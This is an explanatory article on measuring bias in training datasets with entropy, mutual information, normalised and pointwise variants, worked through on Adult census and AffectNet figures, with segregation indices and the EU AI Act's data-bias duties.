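# Entropy and Mutual Information as Measures of Bias in Datasets

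## Labels, protected attributes and bias in a dataset

In information theory, entropy measures how uncertain a variable is, and mutual information measures how much learning one variable reduces, on average, the uncertainty about another. Researchers use both to measure one form of bias in datasets used to train machine-learning models: how well a person's sex, race or age predicts the outcome recorded for that person, such as "hired" or "high income".

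A labelled dataset is typically a table with one row for each person. Most columns hold features, such as schooling or hours worked. One column holds the label, Y, which is the outcome a model will learn to predict. The trained model's output is the prediction, Ŷ. The label and the prediction can differ for the same person, and mixing them up causes much confusion about bias. A protected attribute, A, is a characteristic such as sex, race or age that should not put anyone at a disadvantage, and its values define the groups. Law and policy determine which characteristics are protected, but statistically A is the same as any other column.

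### The Adult census data

Much of the research on fairness in machine learning uses Adult, a set of US census records from the UCI Repository, a public archive of datasets. The label is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, took sex as the protected attribute. They reported that about one third of the records belong to women, and that about 30% of the men but only 11% of the women earn more than $50,000. They used 16,281 records, while Duong and Conrad (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias for Tabular Datasets with Multiple Protected Attributes*, used 32,561, so figures for Adult can differ a little between papers.

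Scaled down to 900 people, the rounded proportions look like this:

| | High | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 180 | 420 | 600 |
| Women | 33 | 267 | 300 |
| All | 213 | 687 | 900 |

The rate gap is the difference between two groups in the share with the favourable label:

P(Y = High | A = man) − P(Y = High | A = woman) = 0.30 − 0.11 = 0.19.

Kamishima and colleagues call this the Calders-Verwer score, and another common name is demographic parity difference. The impact ratio is one group's favourable rate divided by that of the better-off group. Here it is 0.11 / 0.30, or about 0.37, so women in the data are a little over a third as likely as men to have the High label.

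The gap and the impact ratio are both useful because the same gap can occur with very different ratios. A gap of 0.19 could also separate rates of 0.95 and 0.76, where the impact ratio is a mild 0.80, or rates of 0.20 and 0.01, where it is 0.05. The ratio also depends on which label one counts. The shares with the Low label are 0.70 and 0.89, and the smaller divided by the larger is 0.79, though the gap is still 0.19.

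When a dataset has more than two groups, there are several gaps between group rates. Duong and Conrad explain that an analyst can add them up or take the largest, depending on the use. They report that Žliobaitė advocates the largest, meaning the highest group rate minus the lowest, a view she formed partly in discussions with legal experts. Duong and Conrad also use a dataset of four people to show that the gap can depend heavily on the choice of protected attribute. An old man and a young woman have the favourable outcome, while an old woman and a young man do not. The rate gap is zero by age and zero by sex, but it is 1, the largest possible, when the people are grouped by age and sex together.

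### Three meanings of dataset bias

People who call a dataset biased may mean any of three things, and a dataset can have one of these faults without the others.

Representation imbalance means that a dataset has unequal numbers of people from each group, whatever their labels. The Adult dataset has two men for every woman. Whether an imbalance is a fault depends on how the dataset will be used. A dataset of breast cancer patients, for example, should consist almost entirely of women. If a dataset is meant for a population that is half female, a shortage of women gives a model fewer examples of women to learn from. The shortage is worst in the rarest cells of the table, and only 33 of the 900 people above are women with the High label.

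Label–group dependence is a statistical association between the label and the protected attribute, meaning that P(Y | A) differs from P(Y) for at least one group. In the table, 24% of all people have the High label, compared with 30% of men and 11% of women. Some papers call this dependence stereotypical bias. Kamishima and colleagues call it indirect prejudice and propose measuring it by the mutual information between the label and the protected attribute.

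Balancing the numbers of men and women does not remove the dependence between gender and the label. If an analyst discards half the men at random, the dataset has 300 men and 300 women, about 90 of the men have the High label, and the gap is still about 0.19. The dependence can also be absent when the numbers are unbalanced. If 90 of the 300 women in the original dataset had the High label, there would be no gap, but men would still outnumber women two to one.

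Labels can also be wrong or unjust. A wrong label misstates what happened, as when a clerk enters a repaid loan as a default. An unjust label may accurately record an unfair decision. Kamishima and colleagues give the example of a bank that has been rejecting loans to people who should have received them. They group this with unfair sampling, where the bank refuses some applicants without assessing them and so holds few records about them, and call both "negative legacy". They consider negative legacy hard to detect from the training data alone. A table of rejections looks the same whether or not the bank judged its applicants fairly. They suggest using other information as well, such as a small set of records with fair labels.

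Entropy and mutual information bear mainly on label–group dependence. They say something about representation imbalance, and nothing about whether the labels are right.

### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Researchers have also proposed many definitions of fairness for a model's predictions. Most are versions of three criteria, each of which requires two variables to be statistically independent. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and a vertical bar means "among people with the same value of".

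Independence, Ŷ ⊥ A, requires predictions to be unrelated to the group. For a yes-or-no prediction, this means equal rates: P(Ŷ = High | A = man) = P(Ŷ = High | A = woman). A model satisfies it by predicting High for 20% of the men and 20% of the women in the table, or 120 men and 60 women. Only 33 women have the High label, so at least 27 of the 60 High predictions for women must differ from the labels.

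Separation, Ŷ ⊥ A | Y, requires predictions to be independent of the group among people with the same label. Suppose a model predicts High for 80% of people labelled High and 10% of people labelled Low, among both men and women. Separation holds because the model makes each kind of error at the same rate in both groups. But independence fails, because a larger share of men are labelled High and the model therefore predicts High for 31% of men and about 18% of women.

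Sufficiency, Y ⊥ A | Ŷ, swaps the roles of label and prediction. Among people who receive the same prediction, the label must be independent of the group, so a prediction of High is equally likely to be correct for a woman and for a man. Suppose a model predicts High for 200 of the 600 men and 24 of the 300 women. In both groups, 80% of the people predicted High have the High label, as do 5% of those predicted Low. Sufficiency holds, even though the rate gap in the predictions is 0.25, wider than the gap in the data. The model in the previous paragraph is far from satisfying sufficiency, since 77% of the men it marks High have the High label, compared with only about half of the women it marks High.

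Separation and sufficiency require a model, since both involve the prediction Ŷ. Independence can be applied to a dataset alone by replacing the prediction with the label, as Duong and Conrad do. The requirement is then Y ⊥ A, meaning that the favourable label occurs at the same rate in each group. In the Adult dataset, the rates differ by 0.19.

### Why measure the data before training

One reason to measure bias in the data, as well as in the predictions that affect people, is to find out how much the model has added. Kamishima and colleagues, retelling an analysis by Calders and Verwer, report that a naive Bayes classifier trained on Adult produced a rate gap of about 0.34 in its predictions. (Naive Bayes is a simple method that treats the features as unrelated once the label is known.) The labels account for a gap of 0.19; the other 0.15 arose in training. When the analysts removed the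 sex column and trained again, the gap was 0.28, still well above the gap in the labels.

The second result also shows that deleting the sex column is not enough, because a model can pick up information about sex from other columns. Kamishima and colleagues call this the red-lining effect, after the old practice of drawing lines on maps around minority neighbourhoods. They attribute the growth in the gap mainly to classifiers' tendency to discard infrequent patterns, such as high-earning women. This is plausible, but the three figures don't establish it, and they come from one method on one dataset. Other models may widen the gap less, or narrow it.

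Researchers also need a measure of bias in a dataset when they try to reduce that bias by changing the dataset itself, which they call pre-processing. For example, they may select records so that the rates come closer together. Duong and Conrad developed their measures for this purpose. They point out that a successful repair of the data does not guarantee fair predictions, so the model still needs testing.

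Any such measurement needs the protected attribute. Duong and Conrad note that if nobody recorded it, it can only be guessed from other columns, which is imprecise and may introduce new biases. An organisation that deletes the sex column to be fair therefore loses the data it needs to check for sex bias.

### What European law requires

Examining training data for bias is becoming a legal duty in the European Union. Article 10 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes this duty for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people for credit among these systems. The wording as of 27 July 2026, shown on the Commission's *Article 10* page, requires an examination for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Providers must then take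 appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they find.

Other parts of the article relate to the remaining senses of bias. The data must be "sufficiently representative" and have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used. Providers must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. *Recital 67* of the Act, part of the preamble that explains the articles but is not binding on its own, states that the requirement for data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible" also applies to labels. It names historical data as one source of bias and warns of feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs and existing discrimination grows.

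Article 10 and the recital do not name a measure or set a threshold, so a rate gap of 0.19 is not in itself a breach, though a provider should examine and explain it.

The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026 better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, education and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The stated reasons are delays in setting up national authorities and in writing the technical standards companies would use to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had by then published one standard,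 on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

The same amending law replaced paragraph 5 of Article 10 with a broader rule in a new Article 4a. EU data protection law restricts the use of special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex or age. Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The article also gives this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, without obliging them to look for bias. Unlike the duty in Article 10, the permission is already in force, so that companies can start checking their data before the duty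 applies.

### The entropy of a single variable

The law doesn't specify a measure of bias, so analysts can pick one that suits their data. The information-theoretic measures are all based on entropy, which is usually introduced with the example of a coin toss.

An outcome that has probability p carries a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. A certain outcome carries none, an outcome with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit, and one with probability 1/4 carries 2. The entropy of a variable is its average surprise, with each outcome weighted by how often it occurs:

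H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂(1/p(y)) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

Each side of a fair coin carries 1 bit, so the coin's entropy is 1 bit. If a loaded coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries only 0.15 bits, because it is expected, and tails carries 3.32. The entropy is the average, 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. Tails is very surprising but rare, and overall the loaded coin is less than half as uncertain as the fair one. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. The maximum entropy is 1 bit for a variable with two outcomes and log₂ k bits for one with k outcomes.

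Entropy is in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the same entropy is a smaller number in nats. The fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats and the loaded coin 0.33. Papers do not always state the unit. Kamishima and colleagues write their index with the natural logarithm, so their figures are in nats.

In the table of 900 people, sex has an entropy of 0.92 bits and the income label has 0.79. The entropy of sex measures representation imbalance but is rather insensitive to it. An even split would give 1 bit, and a dataset with twice as many men as women has only 0.08 bits less, because entropy changes slowly near an even split.

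Neither entropy measures the dependence between sex and income. Randomly shuffling the sex column across the rows would leave both entropies unchanged, but the rate gap would fall to about zero. Detecting that change requires a measure computed from both columns together.

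## Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information of labels and groups

The entropy of the protected attribute, H(A), measures representation imbalance. In *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023) borrowed this measure from ecology, where researchers use the same formula for the diversity of species in a habitat.

### Evenness and the effective number of groups

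An entropy of 1.4 bits is nearly the maximum for three groups but far below it for ten. Ecologists therefore rescale entropy in two ways. Shannon evenness is the entropy divided by its maximum:

evenness = H(A) / log R,

where R is the number of groups that occur in the dataset and both logarithms have the same base. Evenness is 1 if the groups are equally large and approaches zero as one group takes over. The effective number of groups is

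exp(H(A)), with H(A) in nats.

The effective number of groups is the number of equally large groups that would have the same entropy, and it ranges from 1 to R. The 600 men and 300 women in the Adult table have an entropy of 0.918 bits, or 0.637 nats. Their evenness is 0.92, and the effective number of groups is 1.89.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues give the example of a set of face photographs in which 45% of the people are white, 45% are Black and 10% are Indian. Its evenness is 0.86 and its effective number of groups is 2.58. Deleting the photographs of Indian people leaves two equal groups. Evenness rises to 1, because R has fallen from three to two, while the effective number drops to 2. Evenness covers only the groups that are present, so an analyst who reports it should also report how many groups there are.

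Higher entropy means less imbalance. (The summary table by Dominguez-Catena and colleagues has entropy rising with bias. This must be a slip, since the same table has the effective number falling with bias, and the effective number rises whenever entropy does.)

These measures don't use the label. Suppose a dataset has 100 women and 100 men, and every man has the favourable label while no woman does. H(A) is 1 bit, evenness is 1 and the effective number of groups is 2, the best possible scores for two groups. But the rate gap is also 1, and an analyst who checked only group balance would miss that sex completely determines the label.

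### Conditional entropy and mutual information

Conditional entropy brings in the label. It is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the group is known:

H(Y|A) = Σ p(a) H(Y|A = a).

The conditional entropy H(Y|A) is the average of the label's entropy within each group, weighted by group size. In the dataset of 100 women and 100 men, all members of a group have the same label, so the entropy within each group is zero and H(Y|A) is zero.

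A low conditional entropy doesn't by itself show that label and group are related. If 1% of men and 1% of women have the High label, H(Y|A) is only 0.08 bits, but H(Y) is 0.08 bits as well. The label is nearly certain for everybody, and knowing a person's sex doesn't help to guess it. To detect a relationship, one has to compare the uncertainty before and after learning the group. The difference is the mutual information:

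I(Y;A) = H(Y) − H(Y|A).

*Information Measures Segregation* (2022), a blog post, explains the formula with the example of a server guessing what customers want in a café with several rooms. H(Y) is the difficulty of guessing when the customer could be anywhere in the café, and H(Y|A) is the difficulty once the server knows the customer's room. If people with the same tastes sit together, guessing is hard for the café as a whole but easy within a room. Mutual information is how much easier guessing becomes, on average, when the server knows the room. In a labelled dataset, the group corresponds to the room and the label to the customer's order.

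### The Adult data step by step

The calculation for the table of 900 people needs three entropies:

| | People | Share with High label | Entropy of the label (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 900 | 0.237 | 0.789 |
| Men | 600 | 0.30 | 0.881 |
| Women | 300 | 0.11 | 0.500 |

The entropy for everyone is

H(Y) = 0.237 × log₂(1/0.237) + 0.763 × log₂(1/0.763) ≈ 0.789 bits,

and the other two follow in the same way from 0.30 and 0.11. Men make up two thirds of the table, so

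H(Y|A) = 2/3 × 0.881 + 1/3 × 0.500 ≈ 0.754 bits,

I(Y;A) = 0.789 − 0.754 ≈ 0.035 bits.

Mutual information can be pictured as a saving in storage. The most compact code for the 900 labels would take roughly 710 bits, or roughly 680 if the reader of the code already knew everyone's sex. The saving is small because most men and most women in the table have the Low label, so sex is a poor guide to any one person's income. Mutual information and the rate gap are on different scales, so a mutual information of only 0.035 bits can go with a rate gap as large as 0.19.

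The table also shows that learning the group can increase uncertainty about the label. The label's entropy falls from 0.789 to 0.500 for women but rises to 0.881 for men, because 30% is closer to an even split than 24%. Learning the group can never increase the average entropy over all groups.

Neither the women nor the men make a separate contribution to the dependence, so it would be wrong to conclude that the women account for all of it and the men for a negative amount. Each group is compared with the overall rate of 24%, which is an average of the two groups' rates, so a change in either rate moves the benchmark for both. In *Entropy-Based Segregation Indices*, Mora and Ruiz-Castillo (2010) warn against this kind of reading for schools, where the same formula measures racial segregation. A school is unrepresentative only in comparison with the city, and the city's racial mix depends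 on all its schools, so no school has a contribution of its own.

### What the label reveals about the group

The calculation also works in the other direction:

I(Y;A) = H(A) − H(A|Y).

Before income is known, the entropy of a person's sex is 0.918 bits. Of the 213 people with the High label, 180 (85%) are men, and the entropy of sex among them is 0.622 bits. Of the 687 people with the Low label, 61% are men, and the entropy is 0.964 bits. The weighted average, H(A|Y), is 0.883 bits, and subtracting it from 0.918 gives the same mutual information as before, 0.035 bits.

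The first direction shows how much information about the group could improve a model's predictions of the label. The second concerns privacy. If a bank publishes its loan decisions, outsiders can better guess the applicants' sex or ethnicity. Kamishima and colleagues point out that privacy researchers also use mutual information, to measure how much public data reveal about private data. They suggest that making a classifier fair can be seen as protecting sensitive information when its results become public.

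Both directions give the same number because they are rearrangements of a single formula:

I(Y;A) = Σ p(a,y) log₂ [ p(a,y) / (p(a) p(y)) ].

Here p(a,y) is the share of people in one cell of the table, such as women with the High label, and p(a) p(y) is the share expected in that cell if label and group were independent. Under independence, the High column of the Adult table would have 142 men and 71 women, but it has 180 men and 33 women. The formula takes the logarithm of each cell's actual share divided by its expected share, and averages it over all the people in the table. Swapping Y and A doesn't change the result.

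### Properties of mutual information

Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only if label and group are independent. When the label has more than two classes, it can therefore detect dependence that a rate gap misses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and the employer rejects 50 of each. It gives full-time posts to 40 men and 10 women, and part-time posts to 10 men and 40 women. The gap in the share hired is zero, but the mutual information between sex and the three-way outcome is 0.14 bits because the kind of post depends strongly on sex. The same formula covers any number of groups, so analysts don't need to decide which pairs to compare.

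A drawback of this generality is that mutual information has no sign, so it doesn't show which group is worse off. If someone swapped the words "High" and "Low" throughout the Adult data, the rate gap would change from 0.19 in favour of men to 0.19 in favour of women, but the mutual information would still be 0.035 bits. The formula also doesn't rank outcomes. In the example of the job applicants, it treats a full-time post, a part-time one and a rejection as categories with no order. An analyst who finds a high value has to look at the rates to see which group the dependence hurts.

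I(Y;A) also cannot exceed the smaller of H(Y) and H(A), because learning the group cannot remove more uncertainty about the label than there was, and the same holds in reverse. In the Adult table, this limit is 0.789 bits. The limit differs between datasets, so researchers often divide mutual information by an entropy before comparing datasets.

Mutual information depends on the sizes of the groups as well as their rates. If an analyst discards half the men in the Adult table at random, the rate gap doesn't change, but the mutual information rises from 0.035 to 0.041 bits because sex is now harder to guess and there is more to learn about it from the label. Mora and Ruiz-Castillo describe this as a known weakness for comparisons over time or between places, since a change in the population can look like a change in segregation. In datasets, the measure partly reflects representation imbalance,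 so a repair that balances the groups without changing any labels can increase the measured bias.

### Combined attributes and the chain rule

People belong to several groups at once, and mutual information extends easily to combinations such as sex and age. Conditional mutual information, I(Y;A₂|A₁), is the dependence between the label and a second attribute among people who share the first, averaged over the values of the first. The chain rule states that

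I(Y;A₁,A₂) = I(Y;A₁) + I(Y;A₂|A₁).

The information a pair of attributes gives about the label is the information from the first plus whatever the second adds. The added information cannot be negative, so the pair is always at least as informative as either attribute alone.

It can be much more informative. Let A₁ and A₂ be two independent fair bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let the label be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1. Someone who learns only that A₁ is 1 still doesn't know the label, because it depends on A₂, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true of A₂ alone. Each attribute by itself therefore carries 0 bits about the label. Together they determine it, so the pair carries 1 bit:

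I(Y;A₁,A₂) = 0 + 1 = 1 bit.

Duong and Conrad's dataset of four people has exactly this structure, with sex and age as the two bits.

Sociologists and economists have measured such combinations in real populations, using a child's school or a worker's occupation in place of the label. In *mutualinf*, an article about a software package, Fuentealba-Chaura, Guinea-Martin and colleagues (2023) used enrolment records of 287,546 pupils in the three Chilean regions with the largest share of Mapuche, the country's main ethnic minority. The mutual information between a pupil's school and socioeconomic group was 0.200 nats. Between school and ethnicity it was 0.062 nats, and between school and the two attributes together it was 0.261 nats, almost exactly the sum of the separate figures. Ethnicity therefore gives nearly as much information about a pupil's school when the socioeconomic group is already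 known as it does alone.

Guinea-Martin, Mora Villarrubia and Ruiz-Castillo (2012), in *The joint effect of ethnicity and gender on occupational segregation*, found a similar result in 2001 census data for England and Wales. They combined two genders with seven ethnic groups and found that the joint effect on occupation was slightly smaller than the sum of the separate effects. They present this as evidence against theories of intersectionality, which hold that disadvantages compound each other.

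Neither population resembles the exclusive-or. But mutual information weights every combination by the number of people in it, so a combination that strongly affects a small minority barely affects the total. Testing attributes together is still safer, because the joint figure includes everything the separate ones would detect. However, each added attribute makes the cells smaller and the estimates less reliable.

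### The prejudice index

Claude Shannon defined mutual information in 1948 as part of his theory of communication, and Robert Fano later gave it that name. Kamishima and Akaho introduced it to fairness research in *Fairness-Aware Learning* (2011), a paper for the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. They proposed a "prejudice index" equal to I(Y;A), and developed it the following year with two more colleagues. For the Adult labels, the index is about 0.024 nats. They also gave a normalised version that runs from 0 to 1.

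Kamishima and colleagues wanted to make classifiers fairer, so the Y in their 2012 prejudice index stands for a model's output. The index therefore measures I(Ŷ;A), the dependence between prediction and group. Applying the same formula to the recorded labels gives I(Y;A), a property of the dataset. The two values can differ widely, so a paper that reports a prejudice index should specify which one was computed.

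"Prejudice" in these papers is a name for statistical dependence, and it implies nothing about anyone's attitudes. The 2012 paper distinguishes three forms, where X stands for the features other than the protected attribute:

| Form | What it means | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prejudice | The model uses the protected attribute itself | Between Ŷ and A among people with the same X |
| Indirect prejudice | Predictions differ between groups, whatever the reason | Between Ŷ and A |
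| Latent prejudice | The other features carry information about the group | Between X and A |

Removing the protected attribute from the model eliminates direct prejudice, but indirect prejudice may remain because of the red-lining effect. To eliminate indirect prejudice as well, a developer has to make the predictions satisfy the independence criterion.

Latent prejudice can remain even then. Suppose a table records each applicant's test score, which is unrelated to sex, and height, which is related to it. A model that uses only the score makes predictions that are independent of sex, but the features still depend on sex because they include height. Kamishima and colleagues note that such a model might still break a rule against using sensitive information at all, though they consider such rules rare. The mutual information between X and A measures latent prejudice.

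Their example of latent prejudice contains a small error. They use a single feature that is the sum of two unrelated parts, one of which drives the label while the other is linked to the group. They correctly state that label and group are independent overall, but wrongly state that this also holds among people with the same value of the feature. If two people have the same sum, the one with more of the first part must have less of the second, so the label carries information about the group. As in the exclusive-or, two variables that are independent overall become dependent once a third is held fixed. The example works if the two parts are separate columns, like the test score and height.

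### The same measure as an index of segregation

Social scientists were using mutual information to study segregation four decades before the prejudice index. Fuentealba-Chaura and colleagues trace the index to Henri Theil and Anthony Finizza's 1971 work on race in Chicago's public schools. According to *Additively Decomposable Segregation Indexes* (Mora and Ruiz-Castillo, 2003), Theil and Finizza measured segregation only within parts of a population, such as the schools of one district, and did not define a figure for the whole population. Mora and Ruiz-Castillo defined one and showed how it relates to the figures for the parts.

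In this literature the index is called M. It is calculated as for the Adult data, with schools or occupations in place of the label. The two directions of the calculation match two older ideas of segregation. Frankel and Volij, in *Measuring Segregation*, call them evenness, or how much ethnic groups differ in their distribution across schools, and representativeness, or how much schools differ in their ethnic make-up. (This evenness is different from Shannon evenness, which depends only on the sizes of the groups.) M captures both because it is symmetric.

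Frankel and Volij also gave a theoretical reason to choose M. They listed axioms that a measure of school segregation should satisfy and proved that only M's ranking of school systems by segregation satisfies them all. Theil's better-known entropy index, which is M divided by the entropy of the groups, violates two of the axioms. The result depends on accepting the axioms, which were written for schools, but it does show that the choice of mutual information is not arbitrary.

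The most useful property of M is that it splits into parts. Every school belongs to one district, so the chain rule gives

I(school;A) = I(district;A) + Σ p(d) I(school;A | district = d).

The first term is the segregation between districts, and the second is the average segregation within them, weighted by each district's share of pupils, p(d). In *Measuring School Segregation*, Frankel and Volij (2011) applied this decomposition to US public schools. Differences between districts within the same city accounted for 33% of all ethnic segregation, and differences between states for another 32%, mainly because Hispanic people are concentrated in certain states.

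The same method can separate the influence of two variables when neither is a subdivision of the other. In their 2003 paper, Mora and Ruiz-Castillo analysed a 1977 survey of 71,864 Spanish workers, 28.6% of them women. They sorted the workers into 29 occupations and 11 categories of age and education. Occupation and category together carried 0.3005 bits about a worker's sex, roughly a third of the total uncertainty of 0.86 bits. The chain rule divides this figure in two ways:

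| Starting with | Carried by the first variable | Added by the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 0.2701 | 0.0304 | 0.3005 |
| Age and education | 0.0176 | 0.2829 | 0.3005 |

In either order, nearly all the segregation lies between occupations. Men and women of the same age and education still worked in very different jobs. The share of workers with secondary or college education rose from 20% to 54% by 1992, but total segregation fell only to 0.2933 bits, a change too small to distinguish from sampling error.

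A label with several classes can be split up in the same way. In the job applicant example, the first step is whether a person was hired, and the second is what kind of post they got if they were. The first step contributes 0 bits and the second 0.14 bits, so all of the dependence arises in the choice between full-time and part-time posts, and an auditor can investigate that decision.

The within and between parts can't be interpreted in the same way, however. In their 2010 paper, Mora and Ruiz-Castillo show that the within part is the amount by which segregation would fall if every school had the same ethnic mix as its district. They also show that the between part can't be read as the fall that would follow if every district had the same mix as the country and segregation inside the districts stayed the same. Such a change is generally impossible, because changing a district's mix also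 changes how segregated its schools are relative to it. The 32% of segregation that Frankel and Volij attribute to differences between states is therefore the share that would remain if those differences were the only ones, not a forecast of how far segregation would fall if the states became alike.

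## Normalised and pointwise versions

The upper limit on mutual information, 0.789 bits in the Adult table, can be far lower in another dataset. In an invented example, a firm promoted 30 of its 500 men and 5 of its 500 women last year. Only 3.5% of the staff were promoted, so the label's entropy, which sets the limit, is 0.219 bits. The mutual information is 0.015 bits, less than half the Adult figure, yet men were six times as likely as women to be promoted. In *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) call it a fundamental difficulty with mutual information that what counts as a large value depends on the application.

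Dividing mutual information by an entropy gives a score between 0 and 1. It also cancels the unit, so the score is the same whether a paper uses bits or nats. But several entropies can be used as the divisor, and they give different scores.

### Four ways to normalise

Dividing by the entropy of the label gives the share of the uncertainty about the label that disappears once the group is known:

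I(Y;A) / H(Y) = 0.035 / 0.789 ≈ 0.045.

In the Adult table, learning a person's sex removes about 4.5% of the uncertainty about their income class. Dividing by the entropy of the group gives the share for the opposite direction:

I(Y;A) / H(A) = 0.035 / 0.918 ≈ 0.038.

Learning a person's income class removes 3.8% of the uncertainty about their sex. Statisticians call both ratios Theil's U, or the uncertainty coefficient. The second has the same formula as Theil's entropy index of segregation. Papers write the two directions differently, so it helps to check which entropy is in the denominator.

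U can differ a lot between the two directions when one variable is more detailed than the other. Jerdee and colleagues give the example of merging nine groups of three objects into three groups of nine. An object's small group determines its large group, so U is 1 in that direction. Its large group narrows its small group from nine possibilities to three, so U is 0.5 in the other direction.

Some researchers prefer a single score that treats label and group alike. Kamishima and colleagues normalised their prejudice index by the geometric mean of the two entropies:

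I(Y;A) / √(H(Y) H(A)) ≈ 0.041.

Mutual information divided by the geometric mean of the two variables' entropies equals the geometric mean of the two values of Theil's U. It is convenient for a summary, but it does not generally give the share of uncertainty about one variable that is removed by knowing the other.

The last version divides by the joint entropy, H(Y,A), which is the uncertainty about label and group together:

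I(Y;A) / H(Y,A) = 0.035 / 1.672 ≈ 0.021.

The joint entropy equals H(Y) + H(A) − I(Y;A), so this score is the share of the total uncertainty that label and group have in common. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2022) used it to measure stereotypes in a dataset in *Assessing Demographic Bias Transfer from Dataset to Model*, adopting it from Bouma's work on finding words that tend to occur together.

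The joint entropy is at least as large as either separate entropy, so this version gives the lowest score of the four. When the dependence is weak, the score is about half that from dividing by the arithmetic mean of H(Y) and H(A), which Jerdee and colleagues describe as the most popular choice. Both versions are called "normalised mutual information", so two papers could report 0.02 and 0.04 for the same data.

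### How the choice can reverse a ranking

The Adult table and the invented firm compare as follows:

| Measure | Adult | Promotions |
|---|---|---|
| I(Y;A), in bits | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| I(Y;A) / H(Y) | 0.045 | 0.067 |
| I(Y;A) / H(A) | 0.038 | 0.015 |
| Divided by the geometric mean | 0.041 | 0.032 |
| Divided by the joint entropy | 0.021 | 0.012 |

Adult has the stronger dependence on every measure except I(Y;A)/H(Y), which is higher for the promotions. Promotions are so rare that there is little uncertainty about them, and knowing a person's sex removes a larger share of it. The rate gap and the impact ratio also rank the two datasets differently. The gap is wider in Adult (0.19 against 0.05 at the firm), but the impact ratio is worse at the firm (0.17 against 0.37 in Adult).

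Both rankings are valid, and the choice between them depends on the purpose. Dividing by H(Y) measures how far sex helps to predict the label, while dividing by H(A) measures how much the published labels reveal about people's sex.

Normalising can also change how protected attributes rank within one dataset. Suppose half the people have the favourable label, so that H(Y) is 1 bit. Sex, with two equal groups, carries 0.03 bits about the label, and nationality, with 16 equal groups, carries 0.05. Dividing by the geometric mean of the attribute's entropy and the label's entropy gives 0.030 for sex but 0.025 for nationality, because nationality has an entropy of 4 bits.

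Jerdee and colleagues demonstrate such a reversal for the ordinary average, and *NMINE* (2026), a paper on estimating normalised mutual information with neural networks, describes it for the geometric mean. Both recommend dividing by the entropy of one fixed variable, since dividing every score by the same number can't change their order. When comparing attributes in one dataset, the fixed variable is the label, which gives scores of 3% for sex and 5% for nationality. Even with this method, an attribute with many groups tends to score too high in a small dataset. Dividing by the label's entropy, H(Y), can still change the order of scores from different datasets, because H(Y) differs between datasets, as it does between Adult and the promotions.

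### Pointwise mutual information

A single score for a whole dataset doesn't show which groups and labels are responsible for it. Pointwise mutual information covers one group and one class:

PMI(a,y) = log₂ [ p(a,y) / (p(a) p(y)) ].

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm in the formula for mutual information, before averaging. It is zero when a combination of label and group is as common as it would be if the two were independent. Each bit above zero doubles the combination's frequency relative to that benchmark, and each bit below zero halves it. The Adult table has 33 women with the High label, compared with 71 expected under independence, so the PMI is log₂(33/71), or −1.1 bits.

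PMI is most useful when the label has many classes. AffectNet is a large set of face photographs from internet searches, labelled by emotion. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Heritage*, counted its training images by emotion and gender before using them for experiments on trained models. The dataset doesn't record gender, so they relied on guesses by FairFace, a model that estimates gender, race and age from a face. The PMI values below follow from their counts:

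| Emotion | Women | Men | Share of women | PMI, women | PMI, men | Part of total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 6,962 | 17,803 | 28% | −0.85 | 0.54 | 0.0131 |
| Happy | 79,797 | 54,241 | 60% | 0.24 | −0.29 | 0.0112 |
| Neutral | 33,708 | 40,858 | 45% | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.0022 |
| Sad | 11,175 | 14,156 | 44% | −0.20 | 0.18 | 0.0011 |
| Surprise | 6,439 | 7,588 | 46% | −0.14 | 0.13 | 0.0003 |
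| Disgust | 1,733 | 2,054 | 46% | −0.14 | 0.13 | 0.0001 |
| Fear | 3,117 | 3,222 | 49% | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.0000 |
| All | 142,931 | 139,922 | 51% | | | 0.028 |

If gender and emotion were independent, about 12,500 of the 24,765 angry faces would be women's. The actual number is 6,962, which is 0.56 times as many, so the PMI between "woman" and "angry" is log₂ 0.56, or about −0.85 bits. For men it is 0.54 bits. The average PMI among the angry faces is therefore 0.28 × (−0.85) + 0.72 × 0.54, or 0.15 bits. Angry faces make up 8.8% of the images, so they add 0.013 bits to the mutual information.

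The total is about 0.028 bits, and 87% of it comes from "angry" and "happy". "Angry" contributes the most, although it accounts for fewer than one image in eleven.

Mora and Ruiz-Castillo's warning about schools also applies to emotions, so the smaller values in the table need more care. PMI compares each class with the whole dataset, and nearly half of the dataset is happy faces, most of them women's. Without the happy faces, women would make up only 42% of the images. "Neutral", "sad", "surprise", "disgust" and "fear" would then all have more women than average, and their PMI values for women would change from negative to positive.

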